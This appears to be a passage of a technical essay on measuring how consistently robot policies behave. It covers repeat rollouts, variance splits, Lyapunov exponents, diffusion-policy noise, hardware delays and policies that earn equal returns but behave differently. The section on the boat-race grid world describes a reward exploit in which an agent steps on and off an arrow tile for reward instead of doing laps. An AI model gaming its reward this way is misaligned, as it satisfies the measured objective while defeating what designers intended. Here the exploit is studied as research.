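3. Describe each rollout separately, and measure the distance between every two rollouts from the same start.
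4. For each start, report the mean distance, the 95th percentile and the largest distance. Do this separately for rollouts that succeeded and rollouts that failed.
5. Compare the variation within starts with the variation between them.

The mean distance is zero only if all the rollouts have the same description. The same calculation works for returns. For policy A's breakfasts, the returns on two mornings differ by 25.5 points on average. Half of this is the Gini deviation, one of the measures of spread that Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared as training penalties in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*.

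The mean alone can hide occasional large differences. If the cup robot goes left 95 times and right 5 times, the mean distance is only 0.096, and a robot that always goes left but wobbles a little could have the same mean. The 95th percentile distinguishes them because it is 1 for the robot that sometimes changes sides and small for the one that wobbles.

To compare variation within and between starts, we can use the law of total variance:

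total variance = average variance within a start + variance of the starts' averages

Consider again the cup robot that always takes the nearer side of the table, with its placement error of 1 centimetre. We test it equally often from three marks: the middle, 3 centimetres to the left, and 3 centimetres to the right. If left counts as 0 and right as 1, the results are:

| Starting mark | Share of rollouts that go right | Variance within the start |
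|---|---|---|
| 3 cm left | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.250 |
| 3 cm right | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.166 lies between starts and 0.084 within them. A robot that flips a coin at every mark also has a total variance of 0.25, but all of it is within starts. The figure of 0.084 doesn't show that nearly all of the within-start variance comes from the middle mark. A person who works near the table could predict the robot well if nobody started it there.

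With few repeats, chance alone makes the starts' averages differ. Five repeats of the coin flip from each start would add 0.05 to the variance between starts, even though the start has no effect. To correct for this, the experimenter can divide the variance within starts by the number of repeats and subtract the result from the variance between starts.

If behaviour is a list of numbers, the same split works with half the mean squared distance between pairs of rollouts in place of the variance. *DISCO analysis* (2010) extends the split to distances raised to any power between 0 and 2. *Equivalence Test in Multi-dimensional Space with Applications in A/B Testing* (2018) explains that ordinary analysis of variance is a special case.

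*Generalized reliability based on distances* (2019) similarly extends the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between groups. The extended measure requires only a distance, so it can be applied to whole trajectories. But a low value does not always mean that a robot policy behaves inconsistently. A policy that always takes nearly the same path from every start has almost no variation between starts, so its intraclass correlation can be as low as that of the coin flip. It is safer to report the two amounts of variation as well as their ratio.

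### Four robot policies, run again from the same starts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this procedure in simulation in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They tested four vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output commands for a robot arm. The arm had to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate. They ran each policy five times in each of 60 combinations of task, starting state and instruction wording, for a total of 1,200 rollouts.

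They compared the paths of the gripper using dynamic time warping, which ignores differences in speed, and divided the total distance by the combined length of the two recorded paths. In a separate part of the study, they compared rollouts of the same policy from different starts. The median distances between successful rollouts, in metres, were:

| Policy | Same start | Different starts, same task |
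|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.0142–0.0144 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0.0117–0.0124 |
| π0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
| UniVLA | 0.0053 | not reported |

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which don't sample their actions at random, repeated their paths exactly. The other two policies sample their actions, and their paths varied. Because of how the distance is calculated, 0.0067 metres corresponds to an average gap of 0.7 to 1.3 centimetres between matched points.

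Across different starts, OpenVLA and π0.5 seem equally variable, even though OpenVLA always took the same path from a given start. A score with random starts can hide this difference. The two columns come from different sets of rollouts, though. The simulator also added no noise to the arm or the camera images in these tests, and a physical robot running OpenVLA wouldn't repeat its path exactly.

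Repeat runs also provide a baseline for comparing policies. From the same start, runs of two different policies were on average 0.0082 metres further apart than repeat runs of either policy, with a 95% interval of 0.0077 to 0.0085. Random sampling alone therefore does not explain the difference.

Whether the rollouts succeeded mattered even more. The median distance between two policies' paths from the same start was 0.0120 metres when both succeeded and 0.0380 metres when only one did. Failed rollouts also lasted the full 240 actions allowed, while successful ones typically took 102. Repeats of one policy probably differ in a similar way when some fail, so a single average over all of them would depend heavily on the success rate.

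Physical robots are harder to test like this. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of training humanoid robots for specific tasks, points out that nobody can reset a real robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state. It instead reused the same set of starting arrangements for every policy it compared. For *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for low-cost arms, operators randomly varied the objects' starting positions but didn't record them, so we can't separate the effect of those positions from the rest of the variation in its results.

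Recording how each rollout starts can help explain why rollouts differ. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested policies for a two-armed humanoid from 17 starting poses, with 20 rollouts from each, and recorded which hand the robot began to use. In early tests, the policy tended to choose a hand based on the robot's starting pose rather than the target's position. An overall rate of left-hand use would not have shown this.

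### Has the behaviour changed?

An engineer who updates a robot's software may want to know whether it still behaves as it did before. One way to find out is the energy distance, which *Variable Importance Assessments and Backward Variable Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (2018) attributes to Székely and Rizzo. If X and X′ are two rollouts from before the update, and Y and Y′ two from after it, the energy distance is

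2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The energy distance compares the average distance between the two groups with the average distances inside them. It is 0 only if both groups come from the same distribution. Squaring the distances would lose this property. For example, the energy distance is 1 between a robot that passes 1 metre to the left or right of a point with equal probability and one that always goes straight over it. With squared distances it would be 0, because the robots' average positions are equal.

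We can use a permutation test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the cup robot went left in all ten rollouts before the update and in five out of ten afterwards. We pool the 20 rollouts, split them at random into two groups of ten many times, and calculate the energy distance between the two groups each time. About 3.3% of the splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, so the update probably did change the robot's behaviour.

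The behaviour may have changed even if the test finds no difference. If the robot went left seven times and right three times after the update, 21% of random splits would be at least as extreme. Most experimenters would not count this as a clear difference, even though the robot might now go right on nearly a third of its trips.

In such tests, pairwise distances can't be treated as independent, because each rollout appears in many pairs. 256 rollouts give 32,640 distinct pairs but at most 256 independent observations. Lin and colleagues therefore resampled starting states, keeping all the pairs from each start together. Rollouts can also depend on one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial tasks, starts each job with whatever the previous job left behind, and therefore warns experimenters to treat a whole sequence of jobs as one observation or otherwise account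 for the dependence.

### How many rollouts are enough?

Most advice on sample size concerns success rates. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a 95% margin of about 30 percentage points for a success rate near 50% measured in 10 rollouts, and about 10 points for 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also gives about 100 real rollouts for a margin of 10 points. In one of its examples, two policies had 20 rollouts each and their success rates differed by 18 points, but the chance that the worse-looking policy was actually better was still more than one in ten. The review also reports that the TRI LBM Team, a robotics group, uses 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition on real robots, and 200 in simulation.

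Measures of behaviour need at least as much data. If a robot is equally likely to go left or right, and the distance between two rollouts is 0 when they go the same way and 1 when they don't, the true mean distance is 0.5. But about one in nine tests with ten rollouts will give a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, and so a mean distance of 0.36 or less.

We need even more rollouts to see rare behaviour. Ten breakfasts from policy A have about a 20% chance of including no burnt eggs. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts, we need 299 rollouts. If the behaviour occurs only from one start, we need 299 rollouts from that start.

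Averaging over many tasks gives stable scores with fewer rollouts per task, but those scores are a poor measure of repeatability. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran a system 50 times on each of 54 task variants and then drew smaller samples from the results. With six rollouts per variant, 95% of the overall scores were between 30.65 and 38.51, with a mean of 34.59.

*PINT* (2026) reports an even more stable score. It tested one checkpoint three times on a difficult set of 50 tasks, with 100 rollouts per task each time. The success rate averaged 15.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points between tests. If every rollout were an independent draw with that chance of success, the standard deviation between tests of 5,000 rollouts would be about 0.51 percentage points. The overall score would therefore be about this stable even if the robot succeeded on a different set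 of attempts each time.

Tests on physical robots follow the same pattern. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested each of three policies three times on 18 real tasks. The overall success rates had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points, but success rates on some individual tasks varied more.

### Robot tests that measure more than success

Several recent benchmarks also measure how the robot moves. In the LIBERO simulator, Mai and colleagues measured how far two policies moved objects that the robot wasn't supposed to touch. Cosmos Policy and X-VLA succeeded in 98.0% and 95.8% of rollouts, but the average path of those objects was 0.017 for Cosmos Policy and 0.736 for X-VLA, more than 40 times as long. *RoboEval* (2025) compared two policies that packed a box with success rates of 54% and 48%, too close to tell apart. One moved the gripper 2.7 times as far as the other, with about four times as much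 jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Over all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best on only 33% of the other measures.

These figures are averages for each policy, so they show that policies differ but not how much each policy varies between rollouts. Some measures of instability don't show this either, because they measure changes within a single rollout. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the commands change from one step to the next. It compares measures of this kind with experts' ratings of 908 successful rollouts, and several correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings. But an arm can jerk in exactly the same way in every rollout, so a person who has watched it a few times will know what to expect.

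An experimenter who has already recorded these measures for each rollout can calculate their spread with little extra work. Collecting enough rollouts takes most of the effort, and sequential tests can reduce the number needed by letting the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests from success rates to continuous measures such as the smoothness of a trajectory. On simulated and real data, the extended tests needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed sample size. However, they compare how well two policies perform. To test which policy is steadier, an experimenter would have to give the test a measure of spread, such as the mean distance between repeats from each start.

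## Why does the same trained policy act differently in the same setting?

If an experimenter returns a robot to its starting position and runs the same checkpoint again, the second rollout usually differs from the first. A tiny difference at the start may have grown, the policy may have drawn different random numbers, or the motors, cameras and computer may have behaved slightly differently. These causes usually act together, because each random draw or late motor command creates a new small difference that can grow.

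### How a millimetre becomes ten centimetres

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast two nearly identical rollouts move apart. If their states are a distance δ apart at the start, they are roughly δ·e^(λt) apart after time t, as long as the distance stays small. The exact definition is

λ = lim_{t→∞} lim_{ŝ_0→s_0} (1/t) · ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s_0 − ŝ_0| )

where s_t and ŝ_t are the states of the two rollouts at time t.

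Suppose λ is 1 per second and the robot starts 1 millimetre from its intended position. Ten centimetres is 100 times as far, and ln 100 is about 4.6, so the error reaches 10 centimetres after about 4.6 seconds. Placing the robot ten times more precisely delays this by only 2.3 seconds. If λ is −1 per second, the policy corrects the error, and 1 millimetre shrinks to a hundredth of a millimetre in the same 4.6 seconds.

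A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has dimensions, because differences between rollouts can grow in one direction and shrink in another. The largest exponent determines whether nearby rollouts separate. Motion is chaotic if nearby rollouts keep separating but stay within a limited region, as when a robot keeps walking but never repeats a stride exactly.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions. They used seven simulated tasks with no noise. From each of 20 starting states, they ran the robot for 1,000 steps alongside copies that started 0.0001 units away. Every ten steps they shrank the separations back to a small size, because you can't measure how fast small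 differences grow from rollouts that are far apart.

In the four tasks with a simulated walker or a running cheetah, all three methods produced chaotic motion. In one example, a change of 0.0005 degrees in the walker's torso angle led to clearly different motion after 50 steps. In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 policies corrected small differences, while Dreamer V3 policies were mildly chaotic. These are some of the Dreamer V3 results, where the highest possible return is 1,000:

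| Task | Average return | Largest exponent | Steps for a tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 978.6 | 0.025 | 92 |
| Cheetah, running | 737.7 | 0.034 | 68 |
| Walker, walking | 948.6 | 0.161 | 14 |
| Walker, standing | 973.0 | 0.169 | 14 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the exponents are rates per control step. The paper doesn't give the unit, but this reading fits the timing of its examples.

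The pole-balancing policy is the clearest case of stable returns with unpredictable behaviour. The rewards of neighbouring rollouts converged even though their states did not. The cart and pole kept moving within a region where every position earned a high reward.

When differences grow quickly, discounting may not keep the return stable either. If the reward changes in proportion to the difference in state, the total effect on the discounted return is proportional to δ · Σ_t (γ·e^λ)^t, which is finite only if λ is less than −ln γ. For the common choice of γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.01 per step, and all seven Dreamer V3 exponents were above it. The actual effect is finite because rewards are bounded, but a tiny change at the start can still change the return considerably.

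Young and Pugeault also measured the tasks with a controller that takes no actions and found a largest exponent of zero. They correctly conclude that the trained policies affect the stability of the whole system. But a walker that takes no actions presumably falls over and lies still, so the comparison can't separate the instability of a particular policy from the difficulty of walking.

An exponent also measures only how fast differences grow, not how large they get. A robot whose hand trembles chaotically by a millimetre could have the same exponent as one that wanders chaotically across a room. An experimenter has to measure separately how far the robot's motion varies, which is mostly what people nearby would care about.

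These results are two years old and come from policies trained by trial and error in simulation, so the numbers may not apply to newer policies that copy demonstrations from camera images. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites this work and is about methods that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

A small difference can change what a policy does even if the policy isn't chaotic. The cup robot that takes the nearer side of the table might correct every small error once it is on one side, so its exponent is negative. A millimetre's difference in starting position can still change which side it takes. The exponent doesn't reflect this because it describes infinitely small differences, and for almost every starting point, a close enough neighbour takes the same side.

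### How noise becomes an action

Many current robot policies draw random numbers by design. Suppose half of the cup robot's demonstrations go left, coded as −1, and half go right, coded as +1. A network trained to predict a single action with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and steer the robot straight into the table. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this by learning to turn random noise into one of the demonstrated actions.

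In flow matching, training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise w:

a_τ = (1 − τ)·a + τ·w

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 1 and the action at τ = 0. The network takes the mixture, τ and the robot's observation as input, and learns to predict the direction w − a. To choose an action, the policy starts from newly sampled noise at τ = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until τ reaches 0.

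For the cup robot, we can calculate what a perfectly trained network would do in ten steps:

| Starting noise | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 8 steps | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1 (right) |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1 (right) |
| −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.36 | −1 (left) |

Early on, the mixture is mostly noise and could have come from either action, so the network's best estimate is close to the average of the two. As the noise fades, one action becomes much more likely than the other, and the value moves towards it. Noise values of 1.0 and 0.1 give the same action, while 0.1 and −0.1 give opposite ones. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the robot goes right half of the time even if its observation is identical.

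A real policy uses this process to produce a chunk of many actions, carries out some or all of them, and then draws new noise. In Cowling's experiments, the VLA policy π0.5 produced 50 actions at a time, enough for about 1.7 seconds, so a typical successful attempt involved about nine or ten draws. The policy in *WorldToken* draws new noise five times per second. Once the cup robot has moved some way towards one side, it will usually keep to that side, because few demonstrations turn back from there. But if the first chunk leaves it near the middle, the next draw may send it the other way.

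The alternatives a policy chooses between can also be moving and waiting. In Cowling's demonstrations, the arm typically stayed still for the first 2.8 seconds, so the data showed it both waiting at the starting position and moving away from it. SmolVLA, a small VLA policy that also turns noise into actions, never started moving in 94 of 200 attempts. When it did start, it typically took 3.6 seconds, and one start in ten came after more than 16 seconds. Choosing repeatedly at random between waiting and moving could produce such late starts, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the figures combine 20 separately trained models.

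### What fixing the noise repeats

In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) left the trained policy unchanged but replaced the fresh noise with a single noise vector, reused for every chunk. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot must get past three rows of obstacles to reach a finish line. The demonstrations contained two groups of routes, but the trained policy also produced others. When they tried 300 fixed noise vectors, different vectors led the robot along different routes, including one that the demonstrations didn't contain.

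The choice of vector affected the success rate and the length of successful attempts, as well as the route. In a simulated task where an arm picks up a cube, the ordinary policy succeeded in 38.5% of attempts. The experimenters tested 400 fixed vectors from 50 starting states each, and success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. The average length of a successful attempt ranged from about 180 to 220 steps. On a physical arm, the policy picked up a block in 49 of 50 attempts with one vector and in only 2 of 50 with another.

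Fixing the initial noise removes all randomness from the policy only with some sampling methods. DDIM, a common method for diffusion policies, is deterministic once it has the initial noise. DDPM, an older method, adds new noise at each denoising step, so the experimenter has to fix those draws too. Once all the noise is fixed, the policy is deterministic, apart from any differences in the computer's arithmetic. Patil and colleagues list the resulting deterministic rollouts as a limitation of their method.

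Using one noise vector throughout differs from fixing the random seed, which repeats the same sequence of vectors in each rollout but uses a different vector for each chunk. Suppose the cup robot reaches the table during its third chunk in one rollout but is slightly delayed and arrives during its fourth in the next. With a fixed seed, the noise that affects its choice of side would differ between the two rollouts, while a single vector would keep that noise the same whenever the robot arrives.

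Neither method keeps the robot's observations constant. If the camera image changes slightly, the same noise can lead to a different action, especially near a boundary such as the one between −0.1 and 0.1 in the table. In the tests on a physical arm, the best vector found for picking up a banana succeeded in 68% of 50 attempts. Those attempts used different starting positions, so the figure doesn't measure how repeatable the arm's behaviour was.

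### Motors, cameras and late commands

A physical robot's motion can also vary between runs because of timing, even if the policy is deterministic. If the computer takes 10 milliseconds longer to send a command than it did last time, an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second will be 3 millimetres further along when the command arrives. If that difference grew exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, it would reach 10 centimetres in about 3.5 seconds.

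Cowling measured some of these delays on a low-cost arm. Each time a policy finished a chunk, the arm waited while the computer calculated the next one. The wait was typically 0.17 seconds for π0.5 and 0.01 seconds for ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch. Over an attempt, π0.5 lost about a tenth of its control steps this way. A constant wait would slow the robot without making it less repeatable, but Cowling didn't report how much the waits varied. The study also didn't test whether they affected success.

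Lighting affected whether some policies moved the arm at all. Cowling tested five checkpoints of a diffusion policy in dim and bright light. The arm started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in bright light. For five SmolVLA checkpoints, the difference was much smaller, with 32 starts in dim light and 36 in bright light. Brightness also varied more than threefold, from 117 to 394 lux, among tests in the room's ordinary dim light, which were counted as the same setting.

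Contact can turn a small difference in movement into a large difference in outcome. A fingertip that arrives a millimetre to one side may push a ball away instead of closing around it. In 161 of 1,340 attempts, Cowling's arm had the ball between its jaws and then lost it. Wear also changes contact over time, since a worn felt ball may not grip like a new one. The operator watched for wear and replaced the balls regularly.

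Some apparent variation comes from errors in the records. Cowling compared the operator's score sheet with the joint and camera recordings and found that 27 of the 1,340 entries were wrong. Ten of these were results entered in the wrong row or swapped with a neighbouring result. A swap leaves the total unchanged but can make the robot appear to have behaved differently at two placements.

### When the computer does not repeat itself

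Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order in which they combine the parts can change from run to run. These differences are tiny, but in a system with an exponent of 0.161 per step, a difference of one part in ten million could grow to full size in about 100 steps.

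This may partly explain why success rates in *WorldToken* differed between repeat tests that used the same seeds and the same 1,150 episodes. The paper notes that neither the sampling nor the simulation repeats bit for bit.

Many of the changes don't show up in the overall scores. Across the 50 policies, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.94 percentage points between repeats. If episode outcomes vary independently, this implies that about 20% of episodes switched between success and failure from one repeat to the next. The figure would have been about 45% if the repeats had shared only each policy's average success rate. Fixing the seeds and episodes therefore made outcomes more repeatable, but still far from identical. The paper doesn't separate the effects of sampling, simulation and rounding.

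### The same ten placements, twice

Cowling's repeat tests, in which 40 of 120 outcomes changed, show the combined effect of all these causes on a physical arm. Two of the twelve pairs of tests contained no successes at all. In the other ten pairs, the results were:

| First attempt | Success on second attempt | Failure on second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success (56) | 39 | 17 |
| Failure (44) | 23 | 21 |

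The robot succeeded 70% of the time after a success at the same placement and 52% of the time after a failure. An earlier success was therefore only a weak sign that the robot would succeed again.

The evidence that placement matters is weak. If placement made no difference and each test kept its total, about 35 of the 56 successes would repeat by chance, only four fewer than the actual 39. That difference is about twice what we would expect from chance variation, but this slightly overstates the evidence, because three of the ten pairs seem to come from one checkpoint that the operator tested three times. Placement probably matters somewhat, as Cowling also found by comparing success rates across placements, but two attempts per placement can't show which placements a policy has mastered.

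The tests don't show which cause was responsible. The checkpoints tested more than once were all π0.5 or diffusion policies, which draw fresh noise for every chunk, and the operator put the balls back by hand. The ACT checkpoints would have been a useful comparison, but the study didn't test any of them twice under the same conditions.

### What success and failure leave out

If a robot succeeds once and fails once, and both scores are right, its behaviour must have differed, but the difference may be tiny. One task in *WorldToken* requires a simulated robot to put three blocks in order and press a button down by 5 millimetres. One policy failed in 87 of 100 episodes, but in 86 of those failures it had arranged the blocks correctly. In one of those 86, the button was only 0.35 millimetres short of the required depth.

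Two successes can look different. In Cowling's main tests, the four working recipes succeeded 385 times, and in 46 of those successes the gripper missed the ball on its first try and the arm had to try again. The official check in the block task ignores the order in which the robot moves the blocks. When the experimenters limited one policy's memory to about 15 seconds, it passed this check in 38 of 100 episodes. In 11 of those 38, it had taken an unexpected sequence of moves, left a block more than 4 centimetres from its proper place, or both.

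Failures vary even more. In 282 of Cowling's 877 failures, the arm never started, and 127 were collisions, mostly with the ball but also with the basket, the table and the camera. Staying still and hitting the table are different behaviours, but both count as failures. The share of outcomes that change can therefore be a sign that a policy varies, but it doesn't measure how much the motion varies.

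### Finding the cause

To find out which cause dominates on a particular robot, an experimenter can hold parts of the system fixed:

1. Record the motor commands from one rollout and replay them several times from the same start, without the policy. Differences in the path then come from the hardware and the surroundings.
2. Give the policy one recorded observation many times with the same noise. Any differences in its output come from the computer's arithmetic.
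3. Run the policy from the same start with fixed noise, and then with fresh noise. The difference between these two sets of runs shows what sampling adds.

The experimenter should repeat the runs in step 3 with several noise vectors, because a single one may produce unusually good or bad behaviour. If the path varies less in the fixed-noise runs than when the commands are replayed, the policy is correcting small errors that the hardware introduces, and if it varies more, the policy is amplifying them.

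## How different are the policies that training yields at the same return?

Training a robot again with the same recipe may produce a policy that earns the same return but makes the robot move differently. To measure how differently, an experimenter would train many policies from different random seeds, keep those whose expected returns are equal within a small margin, and check whether they differ from one another by more than each one varies between its own rollouts. Studies so far have done only parts of this. Some hold the return fixed but find the second policy by searching near the first instead of training again. Others train again but compare success rates or leave rewards out.

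### Walking away from a trained policy

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) start from one trained network and look for a different one nearby that performs equally well. A trained network is usually very sensitive to changes in a few directions of its parameter space and almost insensitive to changes in many others. They find the insensitive, or flat, directions using the Hessian, the matrix of a quantity's second derivatives, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply that quantity curves in each direction.

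A direction that is flat at one point usually stops being flat further along, so the method takes many small steps and corrects after each one. For example, a policy with two parameters might have the same return everywhere on a circle of radius 1. At the point (1, 0), the flat direction is the tangent. A step of 0.1 along it leads to (1, 0.1), which is 0.005 outside the circle, and a correction brings the policy back to the circle. After 16 such steps, the policy has moved about a quarter of the way round, to roughly (0, 1), without ever being more than 0.005 off the circle. A single step of 1.6 along the first tangent would have ended almost 0.9 outside the circle.

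For a robot policy, the quantity to preserve is the return. Huang and colleagues estimate it from recorded rollouts of the current policy:

(1/N) Σ_i A_i · π_new(a_i | s_i) / π_old(a_i | s_i)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The advantage A_i estimates how much better the recorded action a_i turned out than the policy's average from that state. The estimate goes up if the new policy takes the better actions more often. It is reliable only while both policies visit similar states, so the data soon go out of date.

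They applied this to a policy that PPO had trained for Ant, the simulated four-legged robot:

1. Record 4,000 time steps of the current policy.
2. Find the change in parameters that would make the actions differ most from the original policy's, and suppress the parts of it that would change the estimated return.
3. Take a small step in the remaining direction.
4. Make 15 small corrections that bring the estimated return back.
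5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and record new data after every five rounds.

The walk ended after 19 rounds, when the difference in actions had reached 1.0 on the paper's scale. If we read this as a KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions, the command to each of the eight joints typically differed by half the standard deviation of the policy's exploration noise. The two policies therefore did nearly the same thing in any single state.

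The difference was visible over a whole rollout. In both policies, the front-right and back-left legs swing once for every bounce of the torso. The front-left leg swings faster than that in the original, but in the new policy it slows down and the back-right leg speeds up instead. The average return over 30 fixed starting states stayed at the original's level, and the forward speed stayed in the same range.

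As a control, the experimenters changed the Ant policy in random directions until its actions differed by the same amount. The policy lost more than half of its return, so the choice of direction mattered.

### How equal, and how different?

Averaging over 30 rollouts can show only roughly that two policies have equal returns. For SAC policies on Ant with noisy motors, the standard deviation is about 1,614 around an average return of 6,752, based on figures from Flageat and colleagues. With that much spread, the difference between two policies' averages over 30 independent rollouts each has a standard error of about 417, or 6% of the return. Reducing it to 1% would take more than 1,100 rollouts of each policy. Huang and colleagues' policy came from a different algorithm and may have varied less, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how precisely 30 rollouts can compare its return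 with another policy's.

Experimenters often reduce this error by testing both policies from the same starts, as Huang and colleagues did. That helps only if the two policies tend to do well from the same starts, but their returns were uncorrelated across the 30 starts. The original never ended an episode early, but from a few starts it stood upright and barely moved. The new policy got stuck less often, but sometimes it reared up beyond the allowed height, which ended the episode. The original walked in 25 of the 30 episodes and the new policy in 27.

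Huang and colleagues conclude that the two policies have different competence profiles despite their equal averages, meaning that each can cope with different starts. I think this goes a little further than the data support. If one policy fails to walk from 5 of 30 starts and another from 3, and the failures fall at random, the policies will have no failed starts in common 57% of the time. With 30 pairs of returns, a correlation anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.36 is compatible with chance. Running the original policy again from the same starts with new random numbers would test the conclusion. If its returns don't correlate with its own earlier ones either, the stalls depend on luck within each rollout, and neither policy has a meaningful competence profile.

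The difference in gait is better supported, because the experimenters averaged each leg's tempo over at least 25 episodes. It comes from only one original policy and one walk, though, so it shows that a different gait can earn about the same return but not how common this is.

### A tie that needs no measuring

In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, we can calculate that two behaviours earn exactly the same return. The task is the boat race, a small grid world where an agent moves around a ring of eight tiles surrounding a wall. Four of the tiles have clockwise arrows. Each step reduces the return by 1, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The designer wants the agent to do laps.

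An agent doing laps enters an arrow tile on every second step, so its rewards are +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps onto one arrow tile, steps back off and repeats this for ever also receives +2, −1, +2, −1. The rewards match step by step, so the returns are equal for any discount factor and any length of rollout. (The comparison is ours. Huang and colleagues describe the second behaviour as a known exploit.)

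They trained ten policies from different seeds on a separate score that counts real progress round the track, and all ten learned to do laps. Then they moved each policy through parameter space, preserving the arrow reward while making the actions as different as possible. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow and making no progress.

The ten policies started out alike because the progress score has only one best behaviour. The arrow reward has at least two, laps and the exploit, which earn the same return, and a policy trained on that reward alone finds the exploit. When behaviours tie, training may therefore produce the same one every time, and it may not be the one the designer wanted.

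### The same return in training, a different one in the wind

Two policies can also perform equally well in their training conditions but differently in others. Huang and colleagues applied their method to a recurrent network (one with memory) that steers a simulated fly towards the source of a smell. The original policy surges upwind on detecting the smell and sweeps from side to side on losing it. The alternative policy moves to the edge of the plume and follows that edge. Across 240 shared starting conditions, the alternative swept less often and stayed further from the plume's centre line than the original.

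The experimenters then changed the wind and plume conditions. The original policy failed in every episode with a sparse plume or noisy wind, while the alternative policy reached the source in some of them. When the wind turned by 45 degrees halfway through an episode, the alternative succeeded more than twice as often as the original.

The returns were not strictly equal. Return and success rose early in the walk, so the alternative may simply have been a slightly better policy. The method can also go too far, and by the twentieth step success had collapsed in all conditions, including the original one. Still, an engineer could not have learned from the training results how much the two policies differed in bad weather.

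Machine-learning researchers call a task underspecified when its training objective does not rule out such differences. Huang and colleagues cite D'Amour and others (2022) as earlier evidence that solutions to the same task can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Would training have found these policies?

The walks show which policies exist near a trained one, but an engineer who retrains with a new seed may get a different range of policies. In a memory task without a robot, Huang and colleagues compared their walks with ten separately trained networks. Those networks processed the task much like the original one, while walks designed to find differences reached networks that processed it far more differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that as networks get larger, they have more alternatives nearby, but training settles on a narrower set of them.

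This evidence concerns the internal activity of networks that learned from correct answers, so it may not apply to gaits learned by trial and error. But it means we shouldn't assume that the difference between the two Ant policies is typical of two seeds. Finding out how much two seeds typically differ would require training more policies.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies that differed only in their seeds. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for models that fit the same data equally well while relying on different variables. Gross and colleagues count two policies as the same only if they visit the same states and take the same actions there, which is a much stricter standard than equal performance.

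In their task, a simulated taxi has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. A program calculated a policy that is certain to finish five jobs, and the experimenters recorded its action in every state. The 100 networks then learned to copy these actions, so they needed no reward. To compare the resulting policies, the experimenters used software that follows a policy into every state it can reach and records the probability of each transition. The comparison is exact rather than estimated from sampled rollouts, which is possible only because the taxi's world is small and fully known.

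Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine other groups, all of which failed at least some of the time. Two policies picked at random from the 100 have about a two in three chance of behaving identically.

Since the 82 policies have the same visits and the same actions, they would earn the same expected return under any reward for this task that depends on states and actions. The experiment found no difference in their behaviour either, and no policy finished all five jobs by another route. All of them had copied one expert that made one choice in each state, so their training did not allow for different routes. Trial and error does, and so do human demonstrations in which people sometimes go left and sometimes right.

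### When the shift gets longer

Differences appeared when Gross and colleagues gave five of the 82 policies more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of finishing all of them:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
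| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The likely reason is that the number of finished jobs is one of the network's inputs. In the original task, a taxi never sets off on a sixth job, so the copied actions include no examples of what to do then, and each network extrapolates differently. The theory allows for this, because a policy's occupancy does not determine its actions in states it never visits. Even an exact comparison of behaviour missed the differences, because it covered only the states that the policies could reach.

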